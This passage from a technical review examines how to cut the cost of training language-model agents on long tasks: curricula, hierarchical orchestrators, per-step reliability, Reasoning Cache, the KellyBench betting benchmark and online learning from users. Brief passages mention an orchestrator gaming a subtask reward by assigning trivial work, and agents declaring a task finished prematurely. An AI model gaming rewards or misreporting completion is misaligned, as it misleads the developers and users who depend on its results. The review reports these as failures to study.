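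Elastic Horizon sets the turn limit automatically. Its target is the number of turns within which 90% of recent successful attempts finished, plus 10. After each update, the limit moves a tenth of the way towards the target. For example, if 90% of successes take at most 22 turns, the target is 32, and a limit of 50 falls to 48.2. On AppWorld, this method used up to 25% fewer tokens per update than a fixed limit of 50.

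The method needs successes to measure, so the limit stays at its initial value on tasks that the agent almost never completes. It also cannot measure successes that would need more turns than the current limit allows, so it can only lengthen attempts gradually.

Long-MDR, the research agent described earlier, trained with a limit of 25 turns for the first five steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. Its developers report that the average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five, so most attempts ended far below the limit. Generating the episodes took 14.8 minutes per step in the first five steps and an average of 25.3 minutes per step after that. If the first five steps had taken as long as the later ones, total generation time would have been about 9% higher.

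The developers' comparison with a fixed limit of 75 does not isolate the effect of the schedule. The fixed run kept training the agent on a stronger model's feedback, whereas the main run stopped doing so after five steps. Results got worse with prolonged feedback even under a limit of 25. The main run later went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training settings to restore variety in the agent's behaviour, which may account for some of its gains.

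### Where longer limits and curricula stop helping

Zhang and colleagues also trained separate models, each with a fixed limit of between 10 and 80 turns. On AppWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model's validation score, based on the best of eight attempts, rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30, then stayed flat up to 60 turns. On BFCL, the score was flat from 20 to 50 turns. A developer can therefore waste computation on unnecessary turns. But most of these tasks may not need more than 30 turns, so the results don't show that agents stop benefiting from longer tasks.

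Longer tasks are the better test. A developer can make them by chaining short problems so that each answer feeds into the next, which makes the length easy to control. In the logic problems discussed earlier, which chain simple deductions, starting with short proofs reduced the growth in training cost. Kim and colleagues also found, in experiments with puzzles, that shorter subgoals stabilised training.

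Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, trained models on chains of up to 256 simple rules. Each model had to choose the next step of a proof without writing down any reasoning. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 98% accuracy with a curriculum, but levelled off at about 45% without one, given the same amount of computation.

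Adding 8 steps at a time took the model to 256 steps, but adding 64 at a time left it stuck at 128. The gains also slowed as training continued. Based on fitted curves, three related models would eventually level off at 51 steps for 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion.

This was supervised training on correct answers, and agents can write down intermediate steps and use tools, so those limits do not apply to them directly. Huang and colleagues also cite a study in which sorting a fixed set of problems by difficulty gave no reliable advantage to models that wrote out their reasoning. A curriculum seems most useful when the model would otherwise almost never succeed on the long problems.

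### How much training must still use complete episodes

Suppose a curriculum uses episodes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, with equal numbers at each length. It takes 72% less agent time than the same total number of 64-hour episodes. But the 64-hour stage takes about half of the curriculum's time, and a 128-hour stage would take slightly more time than all the earlier stages together. To keep total agent time from growing in proportion to task length, each new stage would need fewer episodes than the one before.

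An agent that had already learned most of what it needed from shorter or partial episodes could need fewer updates on full-length ones. With a lag of eight updates, 1,000 updates on week-long episodes take 2.4 years, but 100 take about 88 days, which is within the nine-month limit. For month-long episodes, the limit allows only about 70 updates. Going beyond that would require a value model that can evaluate unfinished work, which current value models do least well.

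Complete episodes remain the most direct way to train decisions whose results appear only at the end, such as choosing a research question or a software design. They also expose problems that build up over a long attempt, including poor summaries and small mistakes that later work depends on. A value model can learn to predict these problems, but it first needs examples of how they turned out. Those examples could come from an older version of the agent or from people, so the agent in training would not have to produce them all.

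## Dividing long tasks into separately trained subtasks

A developer can also divide the task itself. One policy makes a few large decisions, such as which part of a program to write next, and other policies carry them out. Each policy then has to learn far fewer decisions than a single agent that does everything. So far, the clearest gains have come from running independent parts of a task at the same time.

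### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh gave the idea its standard form, the "option", in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option is a skill with three parts: the situations where the agent can start it, a policy for acting while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. For example, an option for opening a door can start when there is a door, controls the reaching and turning, and stops once the door is open. A higher-level policy chooses an option, waits for it to stop and then chooses the next.

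The higher-level policy can learn with a version of Q-learning that bootstraps once per option instead of once per step. If an option runs for $m$ steps and stops in state $s'$, the training target for its value is

$$r+\gamma^{m}\max_{o'}Q(s',o')$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward collected along the way and $o'$ ranges over the options available next. Fewer bootstrapping steps give prediction errors fewer chances to build up.

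Suppose a developer divides a 1,000-step task into about 32 skills of about 32 steps each. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair mistakes, it completes the whole task about once in 23,000 attempts, but it performs each skill correctly 72% of the time. Practising the skills separately therefore provides plenty of successes to learn from.

The effect on total computation depends on how the number of episodes grows with task length. Suppose the number of episodes is proportional to the number of decisions a policy has to learn. A single agent then needs 1,000 units of episodes with 1,000 steps each, or 1,000,000 units of computation. The planner needs only 32 units of episodes, but each episode still runs for 1,000 steps, so it uses 32,000 units of computation. Each skill needs 32 units of episodes with 32 steps each, or about 1,000 units of computation, so 32 different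 skills add another 32,000. The total is about a sixteenth of the single agent's computation, and the exponent $k$ relating computation to task length falls from 2 to 1.5. If long tasks need no more episodes than short ones, dividing them saves no computation.

Sutton and colleagues tested options, in this case hand-written skills for walking to each doorway, in a simulated grid of four rooms. When the goal was a doorway, planning with these skills found the best route from every square in two rounds of calculation. In the same two rounds, planning with single moves found routes only from squares within two steps of the goal. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, an agent learning with only the doorway skills eventually did worse than one using single moves. Letting the agent use both solved this. They also warned that badly chosen skills can increase the computation needed for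 planning.

### Turns and tokens

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) applied a two-level method to language-model agents. The upper level is a value model that treats each turn as one action. It learns by bootstrapping from one turn to the next and can reuse data from all earlier episodes. The lower level trains the model's choice of tokens within a turn, using the upper level's estimate of that turn's advantage as the reward. Only the upper level needs new data from the environment.

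In the earlier bug-fix example, the upper level would bootstrap across 60 turns instead of 17,800 tokens. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues reported that their method needed about a hundredth as many samples as methods such as PPO. This does not imply a hundredfold saving in computation, because the method also trains value models and reuses old data many times. The method suits tasks in which running the environment is the main expense.

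### A planner and an executor in one model

*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into subgoals. Its model first writes a plan and then carries out the subgoals, producing a special marker to signal the end of each one. The model uses the same weights for planning and execution, but training alternates between the two.

To train the planning, the model writes several plans for one task and carries out each. GRPO compares the results and trains the model only on the words of the plans. To train the execution, the model carries out the best plan several times. Since the plan is the same each time, differences in the results come from the execution, and GRPO trains the model only on the actions.

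The table gives success rates in percent on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's shopping tasks, averaged over three training runs. GiGPO assigns credit more finely than GRPO but has no separate planner.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, better of two versions | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
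| HiMAC | 89.9 | 92.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 |

The comparison between HiMAC and GRPO probably did not use equal computation. HiMAC took about 110 iterations to reach 75% on ALFWorld, compared with 150 for GRPO, and about 220 to reach 65% on WebShop, compared with 380 for GRPO. But each HiMAC iteration runs two groups of attempts. If both groups had eight attempts, HiMAC used about 47% more attempts than GRPO on ALFWorld and 16% more on WebShop. HiMAC's higher final scores may still reflect a real advantage, since GRPO had levelled off at about 66% on WebShop.

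The step-matching method described earlier achieved similar results without a separate planner, completing 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although that result came from a single run. WebShop episodes lasted at most 15 steps, so HiMAC's large gain there doesn't show that planning helps with much longer tasks. HiMAC improves credit assignment but doesn't shorten episodes, because every attempt still runs the whole task.

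### Trained orchestrators

An orchestrator is an agent that hands parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company trained one. The orchestrator can create a sub-agent with its own instructions, assign it a task and receive a single message back. Sub-agents work in parallel, each with its own context. Kimi's launch page gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps.

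Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and their messages counted as responses from the environment. Training began with small sub-agents to save computation and later moved to larger ones. The reward was

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, which was necessary because it otherwise tended to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, which left only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

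Moonshot also limited the length of episodes by counting "critical steps":

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_t\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

$S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by sub-agent $i$. Each stage counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start four sub-agents, which then take 10, 15, 20 and 75 steps, the stage counts as 76. Dividing the same work evenly would reduce it to 31. Counting steps this way encourages a balanced division of work, but it doesn't penalize the use of extra sub-agents.

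On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm of agents scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. Most of this gap came from the single agent's limited context. When it could discard its history and continue working, it reached 74.9%, 3.5 points behind the swarm. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many items of information, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. On Moonshot's own set of tasks, chosen to suit parallel work, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent 41.6%.

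The swarm may have used much more computation than the single agent. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100, so ten sub-agents could take a total of 1,000 steps. The comparison is also between a trained swarm and a single agent, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the extra agents from the benefit of training the orchestrator.

*SwarmResearch* (2026) gives a fairer comparison, with two multi-agent systems each given $50 per task on 15 open-ended optimisation problems. Its own system, in which an orchestrator directs coding agents, beat the other on ten problems and tied on two. The orchestrator used an existing model, so the result supports directing agents centrally but not using reinforcement learning to teach a model to do so. In a simpler version, the orchestrator only had to choose which earlier solution each sub-agent would build on.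 MiniMax-M2.5 could do the sub-agents' work but struggled with these choices, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 made them instead. Directing other agents may therefore be a separate skill that needs its own training.

### What sub-agents save in training

In Moonshot's WideSearch tests, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the largest speedups at the highest scores. With a lag of eight updates, 1,000 updates on week-long episodes take 2.4 years. If the swarm also completed training episodes 4.5 times as fast, this would fall to 6.4 months, within the nine-month limit on a worthwhile run.

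However, collecting many separate facts is close to an ideal case for parallel sub-agents. If a share $f$ of the work has to happen in sequence, the speedup cannot exceed $1/f$, however many sub-agents there are. Training on week-long episodes needs a speedup of about 3.2 to fit within nine months, so at most about 31% of the work could be sequential.

Freezing the sub-agents also saves computation. By the earlier estimate, generating a token takes one forward pass and learning from it takes the equivalent of three more. If frozen sub-agents write 95% of the tokens, the training system skips those three passes for these tokens, which reduces total operations by about 71%. The saving in GPU time would be smaller, because generation uses GPUs less efficiently than training does. Separate contexts also reduce the computation needed for attention, much as compaction does.

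### Difficulties and replies

Training a skill on its own requires a way to grade it. A developer can write tests for one component of a program, but a literature search is harder to grade when its value depends on a later experiment. HiMAC avoids the problem by using only the final result, so it has to run every task to the end. Moonshot avoids it by using sub-agents that already have the necessary skills, which works only if ordinary training has taught those skills.

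Even with good graders, the parts may not fit together. A sub-agent could speed up a database by changing its file format and pass all its own tests, but break another component that reads those files. Tests of the complete program would catch this, and a final reward for the whole task would teach the orchestrator to specify the format in its instructions, but a frozen sub-agent would not learn from the mistake. If the orchestrator is rewarded for finished subtasks, it can also collect that reward by assigning trivial ones, which is a good reason to phase the reward out.

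Dividing credit between the planner and the workers is harder. A good plan can fail because of poor execution, and a success doesn't mean that every worker did well. If both levels change at once, each also has to adapt to the other. When Jin and colleagues updated planning and execution together instead of alternately, their 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 92.1% to 85.3% on ALFWorld and from 84.1% to 74.8% on WebShop.

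Freezing the sub-agents makes training more stable, but their mistakes still add noise. If a plan has ten subtasks and sub-agents complete each one 90% of the time, even a perfect plan succeeds in only 35% of attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in 90%, so the result is a much better measure of the plan. Small sub-agents reduce the compute needed for each training episode, but their mistakes make the episode less informative. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses feedback from the sub-agents as an intermediate training signal, which gives the orchestrator more to learn from.

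Only four of the 56 credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey deal with several agents. A companion survey, Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), points out that a log doesn't show what would have happened if the orchestrator had not created a sub-agent. Rerunning the episode from the point where the sub-agent was created, with the orchestrator doing the work itself, would show this, but it could add hours to a long episode. As of May 2026, the companion survey had found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

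Some tasks are also hard to divide. In debugging, the result of each test may determine what to look at next, and a change to a program's basic design can affect every part of it. Sutton and colleagues kept the single moves available, and an orchestrator should likewise be able to do the work itself when dividing it would not help. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator to plan one milestone at a time. The orchestrator runs independent subtasks in parallel, holds back those that depend on unfinished work, and sets the next milestone after seeing the results. This handles dependencies, but dependent subtasks must still wait for earlier ones to finish.

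### A test on hours-long work

The evidence for parallel sub-agents is strongest for broad searches and other tasks with many independent parts. HiMAC's results suggest that explicit subgoals also help with short tasks whose steps follow a clear order. This evidence doesn't show whether dividing a task lowers the cost of training agents for hours-long projects whose parts depend on one another.

A good test would use some software projects that take an agent about two hours and others that take about eight. Half would have components that separate agents could build independently, and half would require frequent changes across the whole program. The developer would start from one model and compare three systems: a single agent trained with compaction, an orchestrator trained with frozen sub-agents, and an untrained orchestrator with the same sub-agents. The comparison needs the untrained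 orchestrator because researchers do not know how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026, *The Horizon Gap*).

The two trained systems would get the same total budget for GPUs and environments, including any extra training for the sub-agents. In the final evaluation, all three systems would have the same token limit, and hidden tests would grade the complete program. The developer would record elapsed time separately, since a swarm can finish sooner even if it uses more computation. Alibaba has already trained Qwen 3.8 on hours-long software tasks, so a large company could afford such an experiment.

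If the trained orchestrator's advantage over the single agent grew as projects lengthened from two hours to eight, and did so on both kinds of project, dividing tasks would be a general way to slow the growth of training costs. If the advantage grew only on the separable projects, dividing tasks would help only with work that people can already divide among a team. If the untrained orchestrator did as well as the trained one, the gain would come from how the agents are arranged and would not require long training episodes.

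## Whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones

If a long task is mostly a chain of familiar steps, an agent may be able to learn the steps in short episodes, where mistakes are easy to find, and put them together when it does real work. Training episodes that last hours would then be largely unnecessary. This argument works well when the agent already knows what to do, but it is much weaker when the agent has to choose a plan and can't tell for a long time whether it chose well.

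### What small gains in reliability are worth

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes a task of $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

$$H_{0.5}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.693}{1-p}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,930. If each hour of human work took an agent 60 steps, the growth in METR's time horizon from 1 hour to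 27 would have required accuracy per step to rise only from 98.85% to 99.96%.

Achieving such gains also looks cheaper with short episodes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and trains with GRPO in groups of eight attempts. With ten-step episodes, only 7.7% of groups contain a failure, so the developer runs about 13 groups, or 1,040 steps, for each group the agent can learn from. With 693-step episodes, nearly every group contains both successes and failures, but each group takes about 5,500 steps. The short episodes therefore need about a fifth as many steps per useful group. They can also run in parallel, and they narrow the location of each mistake to ten steps.

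The formula assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake, which is too pessimistic for much software work. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes can complete 693 steps instead of 69. But Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as a failed test.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every 100 steps, the agent can manage only about 285 steps instead of 693. Short episodes would show almost none of this increase.

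### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models stay accurate over many steps. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so the results depended only on execution, meaning how reliably the model carried out a given plan.

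Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct for fewer than 15 turns in half of its attempts. Larger models kept it correct for longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy fell partly because the models saw their own earlier mistakes. To show this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the history with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number, even if the previous total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A likely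 cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. It may also have helped that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history and that they didn't look back at their earlier answers. Removing old turns also helped models that did not reason first, so how a developer manages the history can matter as well as the training.

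Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than about six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, these results would imply per-step accuracies of 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%.

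These results support the link between reliability and task length, but Sinha and colleagues tested existing models and did not train any on short tasks. GPT-5 had probably never practised this exact exercise, so it presumably learned the skill from other tasks, which may have included long episodes. Kim and colleagues' Sudoku experiments are more direct evidence of transfer, but only to puzzles up to about twice as long as those in training.

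Adding numbers is also much simpler than real agent work, where several plans may be reasonable and the right action depends on what has happened so far. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent attempts and found something similar in about 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark. They caution that judging whether a step in such a task was correct is often subjective.

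### Reasoning Cache

Reasoning Cache, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, trains a model on short segments of a long line of reasoning. At test time it works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a problem for up to 16,000 tokens and gives an answer.
2. It summarises what it tried and concluded, usually in a paragraph or two, and the program discards the full reasoning.
3. The model starts again with only the problem and the summary. It may check the earlier result, refine it or try another approach.
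4. It repeats this as many times as the token budget allows, updating the summary each time.

In training, the model does three of these rounds on each problem. The program picks two of the summaries, and the model makes eight new attempts from each. GRPO compares the eight attempts that share a summary and rewards each one for its own answer, so it doesn't have to propagate reward back through earlier rounds.

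Later in training, the program saves summaries and uses them as starting points, so the model can practise the fourth or tenth round without first generating the earlier ones. With saved summaries, the second stage of training added 9.4 points on a mathematics competition at a budget of 192,000 tokens, compared with about 4 points without them. Although the episodes were short, the model still had to practise from situations that arise late in a long attempt.

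Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model. Its score on the November 2025 HMMT, another mathematics competition, rose from about 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000, which is 32 times the length of a training segment. The table separates the effect of the summaries from that of the training. The rows with summaries use budgets of 192,000 tokens for HMMT and 256,000 for FrontierScience, a set of expert-written science problems.

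| Model | HMMT | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt of up to 16,000 tokens | 39.8% | 23.3% |
| Original model with summaries | 56.7% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO on 32,000-token attempts, then summaries | 60.2% | 33.5% |
| Reasoning Cache training, with summaries | 66.3% | 34.1% |

More than half of the improvement came from working in rounds, which the original model could already do. Training added nearly 10 points on HMMT but less than 5 on the science problems, where ordinary GRPO did almost as well.

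Most of the savings come from the number of segments. Let $K$ be the number of attempts in a group, $T$ the number of segments in a full-length attempt, $R$ the number of rounds the model runs first and $M$ the number of summaries it then practises from. For each problem, the two methods generate

$$\text{full length: } KT=8\times 32=256 \qquad \text{Reasoning Cache: } R+KM=3+8\times 2=19$$

segments of 16,000 tokens. Reasoning Cache therefore uses about a thirteenth as many tokens per update as training on 512,000-token attempts. Wu and colleagues' own formula counts only the quadratic cost of attention and gives a saving of about 430 times. The smaller figure is fairer, because compaction would remove most of that cost from full-length training too. The wait for each update also falls to about an eighth, since only four segments have to happen in sequence instead of 32. Both savings assume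 that the two methods need the same number of updates.

Nobody has shown that the two methods produce equally good models, because the longest attempts in Wu and colleagues' comparison with ordinary GRPO were only 32,000 tokens long. Reasoning Cache also relies on the model being able to give a complete answer in every round that a program can check, as it can in mathematics. Half-built software or an unfinished experiment can't be graded in the same way.

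Rewarding each round separately also gives the model no incentive to use a round to gather information that will only help later. Wu and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their reward scheme and suggest it may matter most on very hard problems.

### Choosing a plan

The reliability formula starts from the assumption that the agent is following a workable plan. Suppose it chooses one with probability $v$ and never changes it. Its chance of success is then $v\,p^H$, and the length of task it completes half the time becomes

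$$H_{0.5}=\frac{\ln(0.5/v)}{\ln p}$$

An agent that always chooses a good plan and carries out each step with 99.9% accuracy can finish a 693-step task about half the time. If it chooses a good plan only 60% of the time, that length falls to 182 steps. If it chooses a good plan less than half the time, it fails most tasks of any length, however reliably it carries out its plans.

The judgement needed to choose a plan under uncertainty may be harder to teach with short episodes. As with MONA, a developer could reward the choice early only if an overseer could recognise a good plan before seeing its results.

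Training on short tasks can also change which strategies a model prefers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after training on mathematics, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The trained model did better at mathematics, but its results on other kinds of task were mixed. According to the paper, training strengthens strategies that worked on the training problems, which helps on a new task if they work there too and hurts if they crowd out the ones that task requires.

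By the same reasoning, an agent trained only on half-hour tasks might learn to start coding immediately, which works for a small bug fix but can be a poor way to begin a month-long project. However, the study tested reasoning problems, not long agent tasks.

### Betting on a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a long task with no set plan. Each agent managed a betting fund through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agent had decades of match results, along with player statistics and bookmakers' odds. On each of 120 match days, it could improve its statistical model, place bets and see the results. Agents made 500 to 1,000 tool calls per season.

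All five models in the main results lost money on average over five attempts. GPT-5.4 lost 7.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2% and Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Only three of the 25 attempts made a profit, and six lost everything. Agents had to place at least one bet per match day but could bet as little as a penny, so an agent that bet the minimum would have kept almost all its money.

The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to bet. If a winning bet earns $r$ pounds for every pound staked, and the agent believes it will win with probability $q$, the rule is to stake this fraction of its money:

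$$f=q-\frac{1-q}{r}$$

Suppose a winning bet earns a profit of £1.50 per pound staked, and the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. It should stake a sixth of its money. If the true chance is 40%, it should stake nothing, and staking a sixth of its money on each of 100 such bets would typically leave it with about 13% of its starting money. The agent could calculate every stake correctly from its estimate and still lose most of its money because the estimate was wrong.

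Grady and colleagues counted how often various failures occurred. The division into execution and judgement in the last column is not theirs, and some failures involve both.

| Failure | Attempts affected, out of 25 | Mainly a failure of |
|---|---|---|
| Used the betting tools incorrectly | 13 | Execution |
| Declared the task finished during the season | 8 | Execution |
| Wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it when betting | 7 | Execution |
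| Had no general method for newly promoted teams | 22 | Judgement |
| Misjudged the chances of draws and unlikely winners | 22 | Judgement |

Greater reliability would have helped. For example, one Kimi K2.5 attempt ended when the agent accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. But Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the agents' forecasts, which were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. One GLM-5 agent noticed that it had no Premier League data for Luton, a newly promoted team, and stopped betting on Luton's matches. It didn't apply the same reasoning to the other two promoted teams and kept betting on them. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent doubted its model's forecast for one match but followed it anyway.

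Experts from betting funds also wrote a 52-point checklist of good practice, on which the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 26.5%. Opus's returns improved in three further attempts with the checklist, which suggests that it could carry out better strategies than it chose for itself. Giving it a library of more than 30 research papers did not help, and Opus made more use of a well-known forecasting method from 1997 that Grady and colleagues consider outdated. Three attempts are too few to be sure of either result.

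Losses are an imperfect measure of judgement. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so even a good forecaster could lose money. All the attempts also covered the same season, so one unusual run of results could affect them all. These scores are for models from early 2026, and the public leaderboard has been updated since.

Taylor and Taylor, whose company built the benchmark, blame the industry's focus on programming and other tasks with few acceptable solutions. They argue that making such tasks longer would not teach an agent to deal with uncertainty or with competitors who have their own goals. This is plausible, but their company runs a platform for training environments, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. An experiment at the University of Hong Kong weakly supports their argument. Models traded currencies in live markets, with results ranging from a gain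 of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. The models that did best on reasoning or programming tests were not necessarily the most profitable.

Neither experiment shows that short training episodes caused the poor results, since an agent trained on whole seasons might have done no better. The software around a model can also cause poor results, although switching Opus to Claude Code did not improve its betting.

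### A comparison at equal compute

A developer could measure how much long training episodes add by training three copies of one model, each with the same budget for GPUs and environments. The first copy would train on half-hour episodes, including parts of longer projects that start from saved states. The second would train on complete eight-hour projects, with about one-sixteenth as many episodes. The third would spend 90% of its budget on half-hour episodes and 10% on complete projects. If an eight-hour project takes about 1,000 turns, the three runs would cost about $4.3 million in total, based on the earlier estimate of $1.4 million for 100 updates.

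All three copies would then attempt the same new eight-hour projects with the same token limit. Each project would have two versions, one that gives the agent a detailed plan from an expert and one that gives it only the goal. Some projects should include early choices that look reasonable but cause trouble hours later, because an agent is least likely to learn how to make those choices from short episodes.

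If the copy trained on short episodes did as well as the others on both versions, developers could largely do without long episodes at this length. If it did as well only when it had a plan, long episodes would mainly be teaching judgement, and the third copy's results would show whether a few were enough. If it did worse even with a plan, it would probably be making more mistakes as its history grew, or failing to recover from them. Repeating the test on 24-hour projects would show whether the gap widens with length. If it does, developers would need longer training episodes as tasks grew.

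## Learning from deployment in place of long training episodes

Agents already do long tasks for customers, so a developer could train on that work instead of paying for practice runs. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn for months or years from one continuous stream of experience, with rewards based on measurable results such as profits or exam scores. They argue that people who rate an action before seeing its results can't reward a strategy they fail to appreciate. MONA has that limit by design, to prevent gaming.

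Sutton went further in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He objected that a deployed model's "weights never change" and called training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulation of it. If he is right, training on longer simulated tasks would still leave an agent unprepared for much of what it encounters in deployment.

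AI companies spend heavily on environments that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that this "pre-baking" is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can do nearly all office work is not close. His example is a biologist who has to recognise a type of cell on slides prepared in one laboratory's particular way. A developer could train a model to do that, but not to do every small task in every laboratory.

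Patel grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once, before release. This matters for long tasks because an agent can't learn on the job until it is useful enough for someone to deploy.

### What the customer pays for

In an ordinary training run, the developer pays to generate each episode, run the environment and grade the result. When an agent works for a customer, the customer's project serves as the environment, the fee covers the generation, and the customer judges the result. The developer still pays to learn from the episode. By the earlier count, learning takes three times as many operations as generating, so free episodes save only a quarter of the model's operations. They save a larger share of the GPU time, because rollout takes up most of each training step. The saving is largest when the environment is the main expense, as in a laboratory experiment that the customer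 would have run anyway.

Deployment also supplies many long episodes at once. If 10,000 customers each give an agent a month-long project, the developer gets 10,000 final results a month without paying for 10,000 months of agent work. The model will probably learn less from each extra result, though. Patel expects the first 1,000 agents working as consultants to learn a great deal and the next 1,000 to learn less.

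Customers also choose the tasks that the agent practises. Few would give a month-long project to an agent that finishes one in a hundred, so deployment mostly provides tasks that the agent can already do fairly often. The agent has to reach that success rate some other way before it can learn from deployment.

### From a user's reaction to a new model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the clearest accounts of live training. It started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject.

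Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The editor logs how users respond to the current model's work.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It updates all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
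5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts collecting data from it.

A simple reward scheme might give +1 for an edit that is still in the code an hour later, −1 for one the user reverted, and a score in between for one the user partly rewrote. A follow-up message such as "that broke the login page" would lower the score.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the current model, which avoids most policy lag. The rewards are still noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress. In a comparison on live users, the training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and cut response delays by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't show whether the same computation would have achieved more in simulation. Cursor still uses simulated training, and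 its *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that model's improvements, including better work on long tasks, to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the code that remained after programmers using Tencent's code-completion tool had accepted, changed or replaced a suggestion, and trained the model to produce that code directly. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%.

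This method avoids the one-bit limit in Ord's argument, because the model is trained on the right answer token by token, as it is in pretraining. But the training was supervised and used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the requests that users made in one day. The steady rise came from better selection and cleaning of the data, so the rise doesn't show that a model keeps improving as it is used. The method also depends on users who can correct the agent, and Dong and colleagues warn that some final code is only a quick fix.

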